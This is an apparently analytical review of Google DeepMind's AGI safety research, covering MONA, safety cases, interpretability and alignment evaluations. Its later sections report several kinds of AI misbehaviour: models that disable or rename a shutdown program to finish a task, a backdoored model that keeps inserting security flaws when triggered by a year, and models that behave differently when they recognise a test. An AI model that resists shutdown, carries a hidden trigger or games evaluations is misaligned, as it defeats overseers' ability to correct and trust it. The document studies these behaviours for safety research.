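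Zvi objects that the division into two sources is close to true by definition. If a system has an unwanted goal, then in some sense the designers must have specified the goal wrongly or incompletely. A system might also pick up an extra goal because that goal improves performance for a while, and then keep it. This is a fair criticism of the classification as an explanation, but Shah and colleagues mainly use the classification to divide up the work. They hope that amplified oversight will catch faulty rewards and that training on a wider range of situations will reduce misgeneralisation.

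### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

Shah and colleagues also consider agents that would avoid specification gaming even if nobody could detect it. One idea is to make an agent optimise less strongly. A "satisficer" takes the first action that is good enough, while a "quantilizer" chooses at random from the best actions, such as the top 10%. If a robot vacuum cleaner has 1,000 possible plans and only one involves emptying its bin on the floor, this quantilizer would choose that plan at most 1% of the time. Shah and colleagues expect such agents to perform too poorly to be worth using. Another idea is to train an agent to act as if it were uncertain about the world, but the purest form of this approach also reduces performance.

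The first idea assumes that loopholes are harder to find than the intended behaviour, but Zvi points out that this is often false. In many video games, the tricks for finishing quickly are much easier than playing as intended. If half of the robot's 100 best plans exploited the dust counter, the quantilizer would choose one of those half the time.

MONA limits the planning horizon instead, so it does not depend on hacks being rare among the best plans. Shah and colleagues call it a notable exception among these approaches, most of which nobody had tested in frontier AI systems. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the plan, it also presented MONA as a way to keep long-term planning understandable to people.

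### Safety cases based on incentives

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. For the models of 2025, developers could argue that a model was unable to cause severe harm even if it tried, though Shah and colleagues warned that this might soon stop being true. Once it did, developers could argue that their monitoring would catch harmful actions in time. With an incentive-based safety case, developers would argue that the trained model should not have a harmful goal because training did not reward one.

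The causal theory could supply part of this argument. A developer using MONA could cite the theorem about incentives. But the developer would also have to rule out goal misgeneralisation, and Shah and colleagues say it is unclear how to show that training has covered enough of the situations a model will meet.

One stress test shows how an argument about training can go wrong. Researchers taught a model to insert security flaws into code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, but it kept inserting the flaws. Anyone who examined only the second round of training would have had good reason to trust the model.

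MONA is most useful when overseers would not notice a reward hack, so it is hard to collect evidence that it has helped in any particular case. Without such evidence, a safety case for MONA would have to rely heavily on the theorem, and the plan is meant to avoid depending on that kind of support.

Shah and colleagues say that evidence about training incentives might not be a complete safety case, but could reduce the need for other arguments. This seems right, because a theorem can rule out one way for a model to acquire a harmful tendency while leaving others open. Zvi calls incentive-based safety cases "essentially wishful thinking" for highly capable models, which suggests a larger claim than Shah and colleagues make.

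A stronger safety case would include a proof that a system never does some harmful thing, whatever its input. Researchers can currently produce such proofs only for small neural networks. Shah and colleagues think proofs about parts of a larger system might be possible.

### Research that pays off later

The plan lists agent foundations among the areas that are relevant to misalignment but not yet mature enough to include. Shah and colleagues say they would gladly adopt such work once it has been shown to be useful. Some of the plan's core contributors had done theoretical work themselves. Everitt, Krakovna and Kenton had worked on the causal papers, and Jonah Brown-Cohen had proved theorems about debate.

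Zvi thinks it would be a major mistake for everyone to give up on longer-term research, and considers Google a good place for it. Universities ought to be able to do this work, but Zvi finds them too slow, short of resources and unwilling to take risks. Shah and colleagues agree that the research deserves investment, but that could mean anything from one researcher to fifty.

The plan's condition is also harder for theorists to meet. An experimenter can show that a method works on this year's models, but a theorist working on methods for later systems may have no results to show for years. Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, but it was 2025 before Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in language models, as part of MONA.

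## How the team's projects changed from 2024 to 2026

The 2025 plan favours measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. The team published accounts of its own work eight months before the plan and fifteen months after it. Comparing the two shows how far its projects moved towards such measures.

### The accounts of 2024 and 2026

In August 2024, Shah and colleagues named the team's three "big bets" over the previous year and a half. The team worked on amplified oversight so that training would reward the right behaviour, on frontier safety to find out whether models could cause a catastrophe, and on interpretability because it might help with both. It also continued its long-running causal research and some smaller projects. One member estimated that the team had 30 to 50 people at the time, depending on who was counted.

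In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team was "now fully in the midgame" and focused more on "landing things in production", which means getting its methods into the systems Google runs.

| Area | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | Theory of debate, and tests of models with no training in debate | Mostly debate experiments, unpublished at the time |
| Interpretability | Mostly sparse autoencoders | Misuse detectors, investigations of suspicious behaviour, research tools |
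| Frontier safety | Largely the team's own project | Many teams across Google |
| Causal research | Incentives, agents and world models | World models and tests of goal-directedness |
| Alignment of current Gemini models | Mainly the job of a separate team | A new group, Deep Alignment, works on it with the Gemini teams |

Theory is less prominent in the 2026 account, but Shah and Farquhar still list the causal group. They hope its work will lead to a general theory of what an agent's behaviour reveals about its beliefs and goals, and to practical tools for studying AI agents.

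As with MONA, some of the newer work began with a conceptual argument, before any experiments or mathematics. The prevailing view a couple of years earlier was that models' written reasoning was too unreliable for monitoring, but Shah and Farquhar argued that it is mostly unreliable on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it to find the answer. On a hard task, they argued, the model has to reason in writing, so the text should contain some information about what it is doing. The team then tested this argument on language models and defined a measure, opaque serial depth, of how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing anything readable.

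### Working on Gemini

In 2024, the Gemini Safety team handled safety training for Google's then-current models, and the AGI safety team mostly avoided this work. Shah and Farquhar explain that the AGI safety team preferred conceptual approaches that might one day work for superintelligence, and that Gemini's day-to-day priorities took a lot of effort and seemed to be poor analogies for future risks. In a 2024 online discussion, a member of the team guessed that working only on present-day safety practice would make its research about ten times slower. They also did not want this work to be the team's main activity while models were still not very capable.

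Shah and Farquhar now think current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will greatly speed up AI research that progress on aligning current models will carry over. They also think some early choices may affect later systems, as may have happened with models' habit of reasoning in readable language. If AI advances quickly, a near-future Gemini model might itself drive research on its successors, in which case that model would need to be aligned.

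This last reason doesn't depend on progress carrying over to a different kind of system, because the model that developers align would itself do the research. The argument from similarity assumes that progress will carry over, which Shah and Farquhar offer as a judgement, without experimental evidence. Such evidence is hard to get before the later systems exist, although developers can check whether methods that worked on one generation of Gemini still work on the next.

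The Deep Alignment group has written about post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. In one write-up, the group traced Gemini's safety properties to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. In two other write-ups, it examined why simple filters on those examples fail and explored training on invented documents to give a model good principles.

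In the interview Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah did not treat success in aligning current models as strong evidence about superhuman ones. Shah had become worried about misalignment because people might be unable to follow the reasoning of superhuman systems, a problem current models do not yet pose. This view is compatible with the case for Deep Alignment if the first models to speed up AI research are much closer to today's models than to superintelligence. Deep Alignment would then help with those first models, but the team would still need other methods for later ones.

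Shah also explained why the team avoids committing to methods far in advance. Two or three years earlier, some researchers had wanted to add more alignment papers to models' training data so that the models would be better at helping with alignment research. By the time of the interview, the prevailing opinion was closer to the opposite, because a model might learn from such papers to imitate a malicious AI or find out how developers plan to catch it. A company that had committed to the earlier policy would have been stuck with it. Shah prefers to solve problems as they become apparent, using ordinary machine-learning research.

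Shah thinks the hard part is putting the solutions into practice. Google has to produce one version of Gemini that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else. The team therefore increasingly needed software engineers and people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it".

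Shah advised outside researchers to offer a solution, a metric or an evaluation if they want a company to use their work soon. The team would probably not use theory that only improves people's understanding, unless it concerned a problem the team cared a lot about. Shah still thought such research was worth doing because it could lead to better solutions later.

### The retreat from sparse autoencoders

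Interpretability researchers want to know which concepts a neural network uses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Ideally, each item, called a latent, stands for one concept that people can understand. In 2024 the team designed two new types of sparse autoencoder and published a large collection of these autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of Google models that anyone can download.

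No list of the model's true concepts exists, so researchers couldn't check the latents against one. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore reported a test on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the model's activations. They expected a classifier based on a few understandable concepts to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so to do better on unfamiliar prompts.

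They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety training, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier based on a single latent could not fit the training data. One based on about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

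Smith and colleagues were unsure what the result meant. The autoencoders may have learned the model's concepts badly, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could lose to a linear probe. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the researchers had used them to improve the training data, which helped the linear probes too. One latent responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed such differences before training either kind of classifier.

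The researchers did not think this result alone justified a change of direction, but other groups were reporting similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a study involving two of the same researchers, found that simpler methods could also detect faulty data. The interpretability group decided to put most of its effort elsewhere, and the team later helped build probes into Gemini's defences against misuse.

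Later work has mostly supported the decision, but it also suggests the method is still useful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the method is strong at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for but weaker at working with known ones. Detecting harmful intent involves working with a known concept. The team hasn't abandoned the method and has released autoencoders for the newer Gemma 3 models.

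The group changed how it measured success rather than moving from theory to experiment, since it was running experiments both before and after. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described "significant tactical errors" in the group's work of 2024. The researchers had tried to reproduce a model's activations more accurately with fewer latents, but could not say what a given improvement would allow anyone to do. They now try the simplest methods first and test their work on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for problems expected in later ones.

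In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the group's leader, Nanda (2025), illustrated this with research at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did not need a complete account of the network to do this. The subtraction might itself have encouraged misbehaviour, though Google DeepMind considers that unlikely in this case.

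### A model that resisted being shut down

The same group investigated a finding by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, which had reported that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the group recreated the situation in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request maths problems one at a time with a command, solve them, and then submit all its answers. When it asked for the third problem, a message warned that the next request would shut it down. If it allowed the shutdown, it could not submit its answers.

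The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the maths or save its work. They then changed the instructions to test this explanation, with 1,000 runs for each version:

| Instructions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
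| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including trying to submit answers early or looking at a file, so a 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. But in some runs with the advance warning, the model did try to disable or rename the shutdown program. The instructions that gave shutdown priority also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

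The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the model's non-compliance better than a drive to survive did. They did not rule out such a drive, and did not expect their wording to work everywhere. The model may also have detected that the threat was artificial. In 89% of the non-compliant runs with the advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

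Palisade's later experiments show why the wording matters. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Google DeepMind also tested the clarified instructions from an earlier Palisade follow-up and found them less effective than its own. The perfect compliance in the table therefore applies only to particular instructions in one environment.

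In the comments, a reader objected that there was no need to assume a survival drive, because shutdown gets in the way of almost any task and a capable agent will therefore see a reason to avoid it. The reader added that developers can forbid avoiding shutdown in one prompt, but can't list every harmful action that might help an agent with its task. Another commenter replied that an agent protecting one task is different from an agent that has learned in training to protect itself in general, and saw evidence only for the first. The first reader thought this distinction was unimportant because more capable agents would apply the same reasoning to more situations.

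The causal theory of incentives helps separate these questions. Under the original instructions, a causal path runs from the model's action through shutdown to the unfinished task, so the model can have an instrumental control incentive on shutdown without valuing its own existence. Giving shutdown priority changes the goal, and moving shutdown to the end removes the path. The group did not draw this diagram, but its experiments changed the parts that matter in the theory. The results are good evidence against the claim that this environment revealed a survival drive. They also support the older worry that an agent may resist correction simply because it has an unfinished task.

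### What the early theorists did next

The early theorists have since worked on different things. Everitt has continued the causal research and added experiments to it. Farquhar was lead author of a paper in *Nature* that, according to Shah and colleagues, uses the consistency of a model's answers to predict which are false. Shah and colleagues also list Krakovna as a mentor in the MATS programme. The table lists selected papers by six of the early theorists.

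| Researcher | Earlier work | Later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt | *Agent Incentives* (2021) and other causal papers | Measures and tests of goal-directedness (2024, 2025); world-model theorems (2024, 2025) |
| Krakovna | Corrupted rewards (2017); causal diagrams of safety proposals (2019) | The team's technical plan (2025) |
| Kenton | *Discovering agents* (2022) | Weak models judging debates (2024); debate training (2026) |
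| Farquhar | Path-specific objectives (2022) | Detecting false answers (*Nature*); MONA (2025) |
| Uesato | Decoupled approval (2020) | Feedback on reasoning steps in maths (2022) |
| Kumar | Causal diagrams of safety proposals (2019); REALab (2020) | Feedback on reasoning steps in maths (2022); *Discovering agents* (2022) |

This table is incomplete, so the two rows that end in 2022 aren't evidence that Uesato or Kumar left the field. It still supports a link through people more strongly than MONA's author list does. Kenton and Farquhar both moved from causal theory to experiments on language models, and Uesato and Kumar studied feedback first with simulated agents and then with a language model. But theory and experiment overlapped for Kumar, who also worked on a new causal theory in 2022, and for Everitt, who helped prove a new theorem and tested language models with blocks in the same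 year.

### Whether the team chooses problems because they are tractable

A group that judges projects by measurable progress may neglect important questions on which nobody yet knows how to measure progress. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter argued that researchers can rarely say in advance how a major discovery will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by predicting its effects, least of all within ten years. The commenter feared that younger safety researchers would give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence without realising they could aim for one. The commenter was mainly criticising other parts of the field, and considered the group's approach more principled.

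One commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Another did not expect anything to "solve" alignment completely but still hoped for large reductions in risk.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and that members of the interpretability group disagree about how much of it to do. The group thinks too many researchers already prefer such work because they enjoy it. It aims to find out within about two weeks whether a new direction is promising, though researchers can deliberately decide to continue, and some subjects need longer. This is a reasonable way to keep people from continuing unpromising work by default, but it could discourage slower theoretical work, such as the causal research.

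By 2024, the team had studied why some neural networks suddenly become good at new examples long after they have mastered their training data. It found a convincing explanation, which correctly predicted several new phenomena. But Shah and colleagues report that this understanding mostly didn't help them improve safety as they had hoped, and the team stopped investing in the subject. The case shows that research can succeed scientifically without improving safety much, though one case doesn't show that fundamental research is a poor investment.

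Shah and Farquhar write that a project on alignment evaluations is usually either important or tractable, "but not both". Automated audits are easy to run, but it's unclear whether they help prevent a catastrophe. A test that a deceptive model couldn't fool would be extremely important, but seems very hard to build.

In response, the team builds the evaluations that are feasible. One type, the honeypot, gives a model an opportunity for sabotage that only a misaligned model would be likely to take. The team bases its honeypots on real situations from deployment so that the model is less likely to recognise a test, which can distort results in either direction. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, whereas Gemini sometimes behaved worse because it interpreted the test as a measure of strategic skill.

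Shah and Farquhar doubt that honeypots would catch a very competent schemer, but think they might catch an early, less skilful one, which would be important evidence about the risk. This is a good reason to run them if clumsy schemers appear before competent ones, in line with the plan's assumption that capabilities improve gradually. If the first schemer is already competent, the honeypots may find nothing, and developers would see the same result as from an aligned model.
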